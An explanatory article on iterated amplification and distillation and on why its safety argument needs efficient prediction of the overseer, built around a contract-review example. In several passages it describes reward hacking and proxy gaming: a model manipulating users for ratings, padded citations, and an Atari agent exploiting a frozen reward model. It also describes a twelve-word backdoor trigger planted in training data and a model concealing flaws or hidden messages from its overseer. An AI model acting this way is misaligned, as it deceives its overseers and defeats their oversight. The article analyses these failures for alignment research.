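# Predictor efficiency in the inductive safety argument for iterated amplification and distillation

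## How iterated amplification and distillation works

Iterated amplification and distillation is a method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check for themselves. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want), set out its main parts in a series of essays that began in 2016 and includes *Capability amplification* (2016). In 2018 he and two colleagues at OpenAI published experiments with the method. It builds a chain of models. A person and many copies of the current model work as a team to reach better answers than the model could reach alone, and a new, fast model is then trained to give those better answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. Christiano's case for the safety of the last model rests on each model staying faithful to the team it learned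 from, so it depends heavily on how accurately each model must imitate its team.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

All training needs a signal that marks one output as better than another. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with cases where the signal is easy to get, such as when a program can determine who won a game of Go, or a person can label a photograph or rate a stretch of driving. They then turn to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough of what the AI system sees to judge whether it did them well. Waiting to see how the economy turns out would provide a signal only once every several years, so the model would learn very slowly.

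In practice, developers use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Optimising hard for a proxy tends to weaken that correlation, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maximises users' reported satisfaction and ends up maintaining false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. Similarly, a law firm might train a model to review long contracts and reward it for how good its memos look to a lawyer who has five minutes to read them. The model will learn to write confident, tidy memos. Missing an unlimited liability clause on page 143 will hardly affect its score, because the lawyer won't have found the clause either.

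Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the resulting trade-off. Training a model to copy a human expert is fairly safe because it keeps the model close to known human behaviour, but the model cannot do much better than the expert. Rewarding it for outcomes lets it find strategies no expert would have thought of, but some of those will exploit whatever the reward left out. Christiano proposed keeping the safer kind of training and improving the expert.

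### One round, on a long contract

Christiano calls the improving step amplification. His smallest example, in *Capability amplification*, is a question-answering model that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person who has twenty seconds asks it how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then replies that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person reaches the answer by asking questions the model can answer and doing a little arithmetic.

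The same process works for a longer task, such as reviewing a contract. Let H be the person and A_n the *distilled model*, the fast model that training has produced by round n. A client wants to know whether a 200-page supply contract is safe to sign. A_n answers questions about a few pages well but is unreliable about the whole contract, and H has only an hour, too little to read it carefully. So H splits the question into smaller ones and gives each to a fresh copy of A_n, so that no copy sees the whole problem. One copy reports that clause 14 caps what the client can owe at a year's fees. Another finds, in the schedules at the back, a promise by the client to cover the supplier's losses from any data breach. H sees that the two might conflict and asks another copy whether the cap applies to the promise. It does not, because clause 14.3 excludes the schedules. Having read perhaps three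 pages, H concludes that the client should not sign until the supplier agrees to cap that promise too.

H and those copies together form the *amplified overseer*, B_n. Its verdicts are better than those of A_n, but each one takes many calls to the model and an hour of a person's time.

Distillation turns B_n into a faster model. H runs the same process on many contracts, and each run produces a record of the contract, the question and B_n's verdict. Training on these records produces A_(n+1), a model that reads a contract and immediately gives the verdict B_n would have taken an hour to reach. A *round* is one amplification step followed by one distillation step. In the next round, H's assistants can each judge a whole contract, so H can take on a larger question, such as whether a company should buy a rival with four hundred outstanding contracts.

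In symbols:

B_n = Amplify(H, A_n)

A_(n+1) = Distil(B_n)

Only the assistants improve from round to round, while H stays the same. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a post critical of the method, notes that the recursion always keeps a human in the loop.

The first model can be very weak. Cotra imagines a first model, A_0, that already does H's work at nearly human level, but Christiano and colleagues begin with a model that answers at random. This model is no help to H at first, so H answers only the questions H can answer alone. The model learns to answer these simple questions, H uses it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those too.

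Distillation avoids the need for a huge tree of people. Without it, H would have to consult more people, each of whom consults more people. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree runs six levels below H, the bottom level alone needs a million people. A distilled model replaces a whole branch of the tree with one quick call, so H makes ten calls in the sixth round, as in the first. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

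Some details of their implementation affect how errors get in. To reduce the person's workload, they train another model to imitate H's part in choosing the subquestions and combining the answers, and this model then generates most of the training data. They also merge the rounds by continuously training a single model on answers from a team of its own current copies, so the training target changes as the model learns. The training questions have to include both the large questions that clients ask and the small ones that come up along the way, such as whether the cap in clause 14 covers the schedules, because H will put both kinds to the next model.

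The new model also doesn't retain the overseer's intermediate steps. The overseer divides a problem into subquestions only to generate training data, and the trained model may learn to solve the problem as a whole, using methods that no person in the process used. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient. But it also means that A_(n+1) and B_n can agree on every contract in the training set for different reasons, and then disagree about a contract with an unfamiliar structure.

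### Imitating the overseer or winning its approval

"Distil" can stand for more than one training procedure. In *imitation*, training makes the model's answers match the overseer's. For questions Q from the training set, it minimises the average of

loss(A_(n+1)(Q), B_n(Q)),

where the loss measures how far apart the two answers are. In *approval-based* distillation the overseer writes no answer of its own. The model proposes one, the overseer rates it, and training maximises the average of

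rating_(B_n)(Q, A_(n+1)(Q)).

In the contract example, a model trained by imitation learns to write the memo that B_n would have written. A model trained on approval may write any memo, which H and the copies of A_n then spend their hour reviewing and scoring.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares imitation with approval. Approval is attractive because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. A model trained on approval might find a flaw in the contract that B_n would have missed, but it might equally produce a memo that convinces B_n and is wrong. Imitation does not reward such memos, because training compares the model's answer with B_n's own and penalises a persuasive mistake that B_n would not have made. Training on approval is in effect a search for whatever B_n rates most highly, which can include mistakes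 that B_n does not notice. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward, so approval has to be considered even though it is riskier.

The two procedures also lead to different results. Error-free imitation would approach HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that person, each of whom has the same help, in an endless tree. Nobody can build HCH, because that would take unlimited data, model size and training time, but it is the ideal against which to judge the chain of real models.

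Approval-based distillation does not generally approach HCH. Its tree also contains people, but between them are models that maximise somebody's approval, and Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. He makes an exception for the case where the rating measures only how close the model's answer is to what the person would have said before seeing it. The tree is then HCH, but the procedure is effectively imitation.

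### Amplify-then-distil training in 2025 and 2026

Several developers now train language models in similar loops, mostly without the person, H. In April 2025, Deep Cogito released open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and, in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), named Iterated Distillation and Amplification as the method behind them. In this method, amplification means spending more computation on an answer, through longer reasoning, checking, or sampling several responses. Distillation trains the model to reach the result with less computation. That July, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the loop to a model of 671 billion parameters, which matched the latest version of DeepSeek R1 with chains of reasoning 60% shorter. The company calls the method an alignment strategy, but the results it published with both releases are benchmark scores, which measure capability. The method also has no H to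 decide how to divide a question or what makes an answer good.

Other recent work uses parts of the scheme. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a model that writes prompts for another model. At first it needs written critiques over several turns to correct a prompt, but it gradually learns to produce the corrected prompt in one turn. *SAGE-32B* (2026) has a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, but its student learns from a separate DeepSeek model rather than from a team of its own copies.

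*ReSAIL* (2026) comes closer to the original recursion. It trains AI agents in repeated cycles, in which a model with access to extra information teaches a version of itself without that access. To sustain the gains over three cycles, the method is designed to preserve the model's skill at using the extra information, because the next cycle's teacher will need it. This precaution makes sense only if such a loop can otherwise make its own teacher worse.

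Safety researchers are still considering the original proposal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it alongside AI critics and debate between AI systems as a way to extend the reach of human judgement. The paper also says that which tasks people can usefully split up is an open problem. The 2018 experiments could not answer this because a hand-written program did the splitting.

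### The claim of safety

The safety argument is an induction. It starts with a model that is trying to help, if only because it copies a person who is. Each round preserves that quality if a team of helpful models is itself helpful, and if a model trained to stand in for a helpful team is helpful too. Every model in the chain would then be trying to help, however far the later ones surpass H. Cotra lists the preservation of this quality in both amplification and distillation among the properties that the method seems to need, and adds that these properties rely on capabilities nobody yet has.

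But training does not produce exact copies. Suppose A_n answers any one of H's questions about a contract correctly 99 times in 100, and H asks twenty. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. H will catch some of these mistakes by asking the same question in two ways or noticing that the answers conflict. The rest end up in B_n's verdicts. A_(n+1) learns from those verdicts and adds mistakes of its own, and in the next round H relies on it for larger questions.

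Mistakes may also follow a pattern. If A_n regularly overlooks promises in the schedules at the back, a supplier who learns this will put them there, and asking a second copy of A_n will not help. So the safety of a long chain depends on whether H's checking removes errors as fast as each round adds them, and on whether anyone can predict where the remaining errors lie.

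## What it means for a predictor to be efficient

Alignment researchers call a predictor *efficient*, relative to a person and a domain, if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors in that domain. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, calls this epistemic efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it takes. The article illustrates epistemic efficiency with an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence won't know the exact number, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to that belief and would already have lowered the estimate.

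Because the definition refers to "you", whether a predictor is efficient depends on both the predictor and the *tester*, the person or program that tries to foresee its errors. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, since any move that looks like a blunder to that player is almost certainly a good one. A grandmaster with hours to study the position may not need to treat the program as efficient.

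The stock market is the closest everyday example. Anyone who claims they can reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large American companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken. Prices are sometimes badly wrong and later correct sharply, but people can't reliably tell beforehand which way the correction will go. If they could, their trades would already have moved the price.

A market removes an error only where someone can profit from correcting it. Arbital contrasts share prices with companies' own decisions. A company may keep a bad chief executive for years even though investors know it is a mistake, and the share price jumps on the day the executive leaves. Investors cannot make money by correcting the decision, so it stands. In distillation, errors are corrected by training instead of traders. Training removes errors that show up in the training data and that the model is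 able to correct. If the data leaves out a kind of contract, an error on those contracts can survive even if it would be obvious to a trainee lawyer.

One commenter on the article offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The commenter assumes that it never keeps a bias it knows about, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. It would then have foreseen and removed any error that people could foresee. The first assumption is the doubtful one for a distilled model. A language model might correctly explain, when asked, that graders tend to overrate long answers, and still overrate long answers when it predicts a grade.

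In another comment, an unnamed writer questioned whether the concept matters much. The writer had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency, which they described as being "smarter in every way" than someone. To them, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seemed to change in kind at that threshold. They were still willing to assume, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to "an average college graduate", because the assumption makes safety easier. Christiano also wrote on Arbital and may have written the comment, but that is a guess. The person who replied conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended it as a plausible result of enough cognitive power.

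The objection is less convincing against iterated amplification, whose safety argument does use the assumption. But the average college graduate is a weak tester. H with a team of model copies is much stronger, and a supplier with a year to study the model's mistakes may be even stronger.

Christiano usually uses "efficient" in a different sense. The slides for *Scalable AI control* (Christiano 2017) set the goal of an aligned system that is nearly as efficient, in resource use and performance, as the unaligned system it replaces. In a signed comment on Arbital, Christiano (2015) contrasts high efficiency with a dumb search that has unlimited computing power. Arbital's *ai control on cheap* expresses the hope of building aligned systems "without sacrificing any efficiency", meaning with only a modest fixed overhead. A model that needs little compute can still make many foreseeable errors,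 and one that needs a lot can make few.

### Accurate, efficient and faithful

Efficiency is different from accuracy, which means a small average error, and from faithfulness on every input, which means always agreeing with the overseer. Suppose a model predicts the score out of 100 that an overseer would give to an answer. One version predicts the overseer's score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, as often too high as too low. Another version scores answers with citations, which make up 40% of the total, 3 points too high and is exactly right on the rest.

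The citation version is much more accurate than the noisy version, missing by 1.2 points on average rather than 8, but it is also much easier to exploit. Adding citations to an answer will raise its predicted score every time. If the noise is unrelated to anything in the answers, nobody can find a way to exploit the noisy version just by reading them.

A tester who also sees the predictions can do better. Suppose the overseer's scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 15, and both the scores and the noise follow a bell curve. When the noisy version predicts 90, the overseer's real score averages about 81, because a prediction that high usually comes from a good answer plus positive noise. The tester can therefore foresee an error of 9 points. Anyone who picks out the highest of many predictions can foresee an error in the same way, which will matter for the inductive argument. The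 model could remove this bias by moving its predictions towards 60, so that it predicts 81 where it now predicts 90.

A careless tester could also miss the citation error. If the model were 2 points too low on the 60% of answers without citations, its average error would be zero, and someone who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong. To find the error, a tester would have to think of sorting the answers by whether they have citations.

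Suppose a version of the model agrees with the overseer on everything except answers containing one particular twelve-word sentence, which it scores 100. If the sentence turns up once in ten million answers, the model is extremely accurate. It is also efficient relative to anyone who doesn't know the sentence. But someone who planted the sentence in the training data can get a score of 100 whenever they like by including it in an answer. So a model can be accurate, and efficient relative to nearly every tester, without being faithful, although a faithful model is accurate and efficient relative to all of them. Efficiency relative to every tester guarantees faithfulness only if one of the testers can work out the overseer's answer to every question.

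A predictor can also be efficient when it can't be accurate. Suppose an overseer receives a 200-digit number that is the product of two large primes, uses weeks of computing time to find them, and reports whether the smaller one ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. A fast model with one second to answer can't find the factors, so it assigns yes a probability of 25%. It is off by 75 percentage points when the overseer's answer is yes and by 25 when it is no, for an average miss of 37.5. Despite these huge errors, a tester who also can't factor the number can't predict the direction of the next error, and would only break even by betting against the model at its own odds. H wouldn't know where to look for errors to correct, either.

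This efficiency is easily lost, because what a tester knows and whether the tester chooses the questions can matter as much as computing power. A person who makes the number by multiplying two known primes knows its factors without any hard computation, and could choose to bet only on numbers whose smaller factor ends in 7. A faster factoring method would also give other testers an edge, even if the model stayed the same.

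### Calibration against many tests

The simplest formal version of efficiency is *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if about 25% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 25% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. The factoring model is calibrated.

But calibration is a weak requirement. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim et al., 2017) addresses unfair predictions, such as a lender's estimates of who will repay. If a lender assigns every member of a community that community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but its most reliable borrowers still lose out. The model that is 3 points too high with citations and 2 too low without them is nearly calibrated for the same reason, if citations are equally common among good and bad answers.

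Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Let C be a collection of groups of questions, and let p(Q) be the model's prediction for question Q. For a group S and a predicted value v, let S_v be the questions in S for which the model predicts v. The model is α-multicalibrated if, apart from a small allowance for values that rarely occur,

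|v − average of the true values over S_v| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every v. In distillation, the true values are the overseer's judgements. If C includes "answers with citations", the 3-point error breaks the rule as soon as α is below 3.

The choice of C plays the same role as the choice of tester in the informal definition. Once the results are in, an auditor can always find some group that did better than predicted, and has to decide whether the model failed to use available information or the group was lucky. The only groups that count are therefore those that some limited computation, such as a combination of four recorded attributes or a small decision tree, could identify beforehand. Allowing more powerful computations strengthens the guarantee. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the restriction with forecasts of rain a year ahead. An algorithm gives each of ten winter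 days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that her city's sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than B's, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

If a circuit of size s can decide which cases belong to each group, and each group makes up at least a share γ of all cases, then some multicalibrated predictor has a circuit no larger than a constant times s/(α⁴γ). This bound does not depend on the complexity of the thing being predicted. That is encouraging for distillation, because a fast model can satisfy a large family of fast tests however slow and elaborate its overseer is. But the bound grows as γ shrinks, and it becomes enormous for a group that covers one answer in ten million. In practice, the guarantee therefore leaves out cases like the twelve-word sentence,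 which are the ones an attacker would look for.

### What the tester may see

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put the tester into the definition itself. Suppose the overseer's verdict is a simple yes or no. A tester T receives a question and a verdict. The verdict is either the real one, b, or a fake, b′, drawn by tossing a coin weighted with the model's probability. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of testers if, for every T in the class,

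|Pr[T(Q, b; p) = 1] − Pr[T(Q, b′; p) = 1]| ≤ α.

In words, no tester in the class responds noticeably differently to real verdicts and to verdicts that the model made up.

The "p" in the formula stands for the tester's access to the model, which comes in four levels. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. At the first level, the board sees patients' files and outcomes but none of the program's predictions. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can run the program on any patient, including invented ones, and at the fourth it can read the code. Passing the second level is essentially the same as being multicalibrated. The noisy scoring model shows why the second level matters, since a tester who saw only the answers could not detect its errors until they also saw a prediction of 90.

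A model can pass these tests and still be far from the truth. If half of all cases are certain to be yes and half certain to be no, and no fast program can tell them apart, then a model that assigns a probability of 50% to every case will pass. The factoring example has the same structure. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a learned model can be incorrect in a way that no efficient inspection can expose.

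The builder constructs a predictor by repeated auditing. An auditor looks for a tester that can tell the real verdicts from the predictor's fake ones. If there is one, its success shows the builder a direction in which to correct the predictions, and the audit starts again. Each correction brings the predictor measurably closer to the truth, so the process has to end.

The predictor size needed depends heavily on the testers' access to the model. If the testers have size s and receive only the model's predictions on sampled cases, a predictor of size about s/α² is enough. If each tester can also make q queries of its choice to the model, the bound becomes s·q^(O(1/α²)). For q = 10 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 100·s and 10^100·s.

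Dwork and colleagues prove that, for some sets of verdicts and a small enough α, no fast predictor can satisfy even fast testers that can query it. They assume only that no fast randomised algorithm can solve every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. The proof uses a sequence of problems, each harder than the last but easy to solve given the answers to the one before. One tester checks the predictor's answers to the second problem by querying it on the first, another checks the third by querying it on the second, and so on. Each tester needs little computation, but a predictor that passes every test must be able to solve the hardest problem in the sequence.

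H does much the same thing when using copies of A_n to reach verdicts that no single copy could. But the tester's questions would multiply the model's occasional errors, so the proof uses problems where the right answer to any question can be recovered from the answers to random questions, even if a few of those answers are wrong. Contract law doesn't have this structure. The theorem also concerns specially built sets of verdicts, so a real overseer may be far easier to predict. Still, how much "efficient relative to H" requires depends heavily on whether H can question the model or only read a sample of its predictions.

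### A market that no fast trader can beat

Much of a distilled model's uncertainty is about what a known procedure would conclude, as in the factoring example. Ordinary probability theory handles this uncertainty badly because it treats anything that follows from known facts as already known. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of such uncertainty that turns the market analogy into a definition.

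"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Once the claim is proved, each new share still costs 50 cents but is certain to pay $1. The trader's profit then grows without limit, while its maximum possible loss is fixed.

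A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, across all the possibilities that the theorems proved so far leave open, is bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time each day grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use.

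Many other properties follow. If no such trader can find a pattern in certain far-off digits of pi, a logical inductor will learn to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7. A logical inductor is also free of detectable bias in a stronger sense than calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can cheat at calibration by giving 80% to claims it is sure of, to make up for other 80% predictions that come true too rarely. A fast trader would notice those underpriced claims and buy them.

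The guarantee against bias is strongest where a fast program can work out how each earlier prediction turned out before the next one is due. Training a model on the overseer's verdicts could provide that feedback, but the feedback stops once the model is at work and the overseer no longer checks it. Without feedback, even a good reasoner can appear badly biased. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit decides whether all the claims in a block are true. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but after a billion true claims in a row, a reasoner that gave that probability will look heavily biased. Copies of a model that share an error can produce misleading records in a similar way.

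The main limitation is that all this holds only in the long run. A trader may win many times before the prices adjust, as long as its winnings eventually stop growing, and the theory puts no useful limit on how long that takes. For a model reviewing contracts, a few large losses could matter.

HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is like one day in a logical inductor's market. The tree may contain an enormous amount of thought, but all of it comes from a fixed person at a fixed moment, who never learns a better way to split up questions. A logical inductor changes its methods as results come in. In one variant, traders can consult the market itself while deciding what to buy, so each day's prices already reflect the kind of self-consultation that defines HCH, and the next day's prices improve on them. A theorem also shows that a logical inductor trusts its future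 prices more than its present ones. HCH has no comparable result showing that a person should trust the tree's answers more than their own.

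## The inductive argument and where it needs efficient prediction

Christiano stated the inductive safety argument most explicitly in *ALBA*, a February 2016 post about one version of the amplify-and-distil loop. The step from one aligned model to the next relies on two assumptions about prediction, and Christiano stated only one of them.

### Two lemmas and a base case

ALBA tracks both how capable each system is and whether it is aligned. Roughly, a system is *aligned at capacity c* if it pursues what H wants about as well as a system of capability c could. The definition has to include capability because an overseer can have the right goals and still be too weak to judge the model it is training.

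The bootstrapping lemma covers amplification. If A_n is aligned at capacity c, then B_n, the team of H and many copies of A_n, is aligned at some higher capacity. The oversight lemma covers distillation. If an aligned overseer is more capable than the model it trains, the trained model is aligned at its own, lower capacity. The base case is H, who is trivially aligned and can therefore train a weaker aligned model, A_0.

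Successive models can become more capable even though each is weaker than its overseer. As an invented example, suppose H has capacity 10 and trains A_0 to capacity 8. H and many copies of A_0 together reach 13, so they can oversee a model of capacity 11, which surpasses H. H and many copies of that model reach 17, and so on.

Developers have to keep each new model less capable than its overseer, for example by limiting its size or training. This is harder than it may seem because capability consists of many skills. A model might be worse than its overseer at nearly everything but better at guessing which phrases will impress a tired reader. The oversight lemma guarantees nothing about how the model uses that skill.

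The order of the rounds matters too. Christiano has pointed out a danger in merging them, as the 2018 experiments did. A model that helps to oversee itself can influence the ratings that train it, and distorted ratings may reward further distortion. H can guard against this by sometimes working without the model or by consulting an older version, but both precautions partly restore the separation between rounds.

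### The four steps behind the oversight lemma

The bootstrapping lemma is mainly a claim about teamwork, that well-meaning assistants and a well-meaning person make a well-meaning team. The oversight lemma is where prediction comes in. In the notation used here, the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Training rewards A_(n+1) for actions that B_n rates highly, so A_(n+1) chooses the action that it expects B_n to rate highest.
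2. B_n is better informed than A_(n+1), so A_(n+1) cannot foresee errors in B_n's ratings.
3. A_(n+1) therefore expects the action it chooses to be as good as its rating, and the action with the highest expected rating is also the one that A_(n+1) expects to be best.
4. So A_(n+1) acts as a system of its capacity would if it simply wanted what B_n wants, which makes it aligned at that capacity.

Step 2 is *overseer efficiency*. In the previous section's terms, B_n's ratings are efficient relative to the tester, A_(n+1). Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the same condition for a strong agent that controls a weaker agent's reward. If, relative to the weaker agent, the reward is an efficient estimate of an action's true value, then maximising the reward and maximising the true value are the same from that agent's perspective.

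Step 1 contains the other assumption. B_n may take an hour to produce each rating, and training may need millions of them. Developers can address this by training a *reward model* to predict the ratings, then rewarding A_(n+1) according to the predictions. The scheme in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* uses prediction from the start, estimating an overseer's approval by predicting what the overseer would say if asked. Even without a reward model, A_(n+1) must choose its action before B_n sees it, so it relies on some forecast of the rating.

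The model therefore acts on predicted ratings, while the rest of the argument is about real ones. To connect the two, the argument needs *predictor efficiency*, the premise that A_(n+1), together with any reward model that trains it, predicts B_n's judgements without errors that the tester can foresee. The tester is the training process, which can try millions of answers and reinforce whatever scores well. Christiano did not list this premise; it is a reconstruction of what step 1 needs to work.

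The inductive argument needs efficient prediction because even a small prediction error can make training favour the worse answer. The reward model from the previous section scores answers with citations 3 points too high. B_n would give a plain memo 70 and a memo padded with irrelevant citations 68, but the reward model predicts 70 and 71, so training favours the padded memo. B_n's judgement was right about both memos, but training used only the reward model's predictions.

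*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example of such a failure from Atari video games. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new game-playing agent from scratch. Over time, the agent's predicted score rose while its real score fell sharply. A person who keeps giving feedback can correct the loopholes that the agent finds, but only while training continues. Predictor efficiency is therefore more plausible for a reward model that keeps learning than for a frozen one.

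### Why a better-informed overseer is enough for ideal reasoners

In *Adequate oversight*, Christiano studied step 2 with idealised Bayesian reasoners, who start from the same assumptions and draw every conclusion their information supports. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, meaning how good it is for H. Let I be everything A_(n+1) knows and J everything B_n knows. B_n rates each action at its expected value:

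R(a) = E[U(a) | J].

Now suppose B_n knows everything that A_(n+1) knows, and perhaps more. The rating that A_(n+1) expects is then

E[R(a) | I] = E[ E[U(a) | J] | I ] = E[U(a) | I].

The last equality is the law of iterated expectations. If someone knows everything you know and more, your best guess at their estimate is your own estimate. So for each action, the rating A_(n+1) expects equals the value it expects, and ranking the actions by either gives the same order.

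A_(n+1) must decide whether to recommend signing the supply contract. Signing is worth 100 to the client if the cap in clause 14 covers the promise about data breaches and −200 if it does not, while refusing is worth 0. A_(n+1) assigns an 80% probability to the cap covering the promise, so the expected value of signing is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. B_n will check the clause and rate the recommendation at either 100 or −200. The expected rating is also 40, so A_(n+1) recommends signing whether it optimizes for the client's benefit or only for its rating.

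The result depends on B_n knowing *everything* relevant that A_(n+1) knows. Otherwise, oversight can fail even when B_n is better informed overall. Suppose A_(n+1) has seen a side letter that excludes the promise from the cap. B_n has studied the rest of the contract far more closely but hasn't seen the letter, so it still puts the chance at 80% and rates signing at 40. A_(n+1) knows that signing would cost the client 200, yet it gets a better rating for recommending signing than for advising against it.

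Real reasoners with the same documents can also know different things because they have done different calculations. Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. An agent finds one complete solution and submits part of it, and the overseer wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. The overseer may be the better puzzle solver, but the solutions it finds will mostly be inconsistent with the agent's grid. The overseer therefore can't tell whether the grid can be completed, although the agent knows it can.

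### The action the model has thought about most

Christiano himself identified the weak point in the argument, which is the move from step 2 to step 3. A_(n+1) may know less than B_n about a typical action, but it considers many actions, examines the promising ones, and submits one that it has probably thought about more than any other. B_n has to judge that particular action, perhaps without knowing how A_(n+1) arrived at it. So A_(n+1) may know something about the action that B_n missed, even if B_n has thought for a hundred times as long in total.

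Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating also causes trouble when nobody has special knowledge. Suppose A_(n+1) predicts the ratings of 100 equally good actions, and each prediction is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the prediction for the chosen action will be about 25 points too high on average. With 10 actions the excess would be about 15 points, and with 1,000 about 32.

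Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in business decisions. They show that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth zero. With noise of one unit, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

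Prediction errors do no harm when all the options are equally good, but they do when some predictions are noisier than others. Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating then tends to select the actions whose ratings the model predicts least accurately. Suppose 50 of the actions are ordinary memos that should be rated 60, and A_(n+1) can predict their ratings to within about 2 points. The other 50 have strange structures and should be rated only 50, but the noise in their predicted ratings is 10 points. The highest predicted rating will be about 64 among the ordinary memos and about 72 among the strange ones. A_(n+1) will therefore almost always choose a strange memo, which is 10 points worse than an ordinary one.

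The excess disappears if the predictions are already corrected for their own noise. The noisy scoring model from the previous section could do this by moving its predictions towards the average. Smith and Winkler recommend the same Bayesian correction.

In general, let p_1, …, p_k be the predicted ratings of k actions and R_1, …, R_k the real ones. Suppose that, for every action i,

E[R_i | p_1, …, p_k] = p_i.

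The list of predictions determines which action has the highest prediction. Knowing that it is action i therefore adds no information beyond the list, so the action's expected rating is still p_i and the excess is zero for any number of actions.

Calibrated predictions are enough if the actions are unrelated, but related actions need the full condition. Suppose memo X's predicted rating is always 50, and memo Y's is 45 or 55 equally often. Both memos depend on the same reading of a difficult clause. When Y's prediction is 45, X's real rating is 40, and when Y's prediction is 55, X's real rating is 60. X's real rating averages 50, so its prediction is calibrated. But A_(n+1) chooses X only when Y's prediction is 45, so X's real rating is 10 points below its prediction every time it is chosen.

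Predictor efficiency therefore has to hold relative to a tester who sees all the predictions together. A guarantee that errors average out across typical answers is too weak, because training and choice both favour answers with high predictions. Such a guarantee is also too weak for B_n's ratings as estimates of true value. But recalibrating the ratings cannot fix the problem that Christiano found. In the Sudoku example, even if B_n gave every grid a perfectly calibrated score, the agent would still know which grids have solutions.

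### Showing the overseer the model's reasoning

Christiano proposes to repair the argument by letting B_n see how A_(n+1) reached its decision. If B_n sees the side letter, or the complete Sudoku solution, it has all the information that A_(n+1) used, and the iterated-expectation argument works again. The main difficulty, raised on Arbital, is that B_n then has to understand something about A_(n+1)'s reasoning. In a neural network, that reasoning consists of millions of numbers, which B_n could see without understanding.

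In another version, the agent also explains its actions. According to Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Christiano suggested training an agent to choose an action and an explanation together. Its reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders' objection concerns actions that look worse once the overseer understands them.

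Suppose B_n rates a flawed memo 80 if it misses the flaw and 50 if the model explains it, and the most informative explanation earns a bonus of 20. Staying silent earns 80 and a full explanation earns 70, so the model says nothing. Raising the maximum bonus to 40 raises the reward for a full explanation to 90. But a sound, simple memo rated 75 might leave little to explain and earn a bonus of only 5, for a reward of 80. The model now does better by writing a flawed memo and fully explaining the flaw. A comment on Arbital's article warns of this second problem, that an agent with such a reward will choose actions for how much there is to explain about them.

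Explanations also work better when the evidence supports the agent's work than when it counts against it. The agent with the Sudoku grid can prove its case by revealing the full solution. Arbital contrasts this with an overseer who wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. If the overseer can't tell the two kinds of picture apart, it has to give them the same score. It therefore needs the agent to volunteer any hidden message, even though the message is evidence against the agent's own work.

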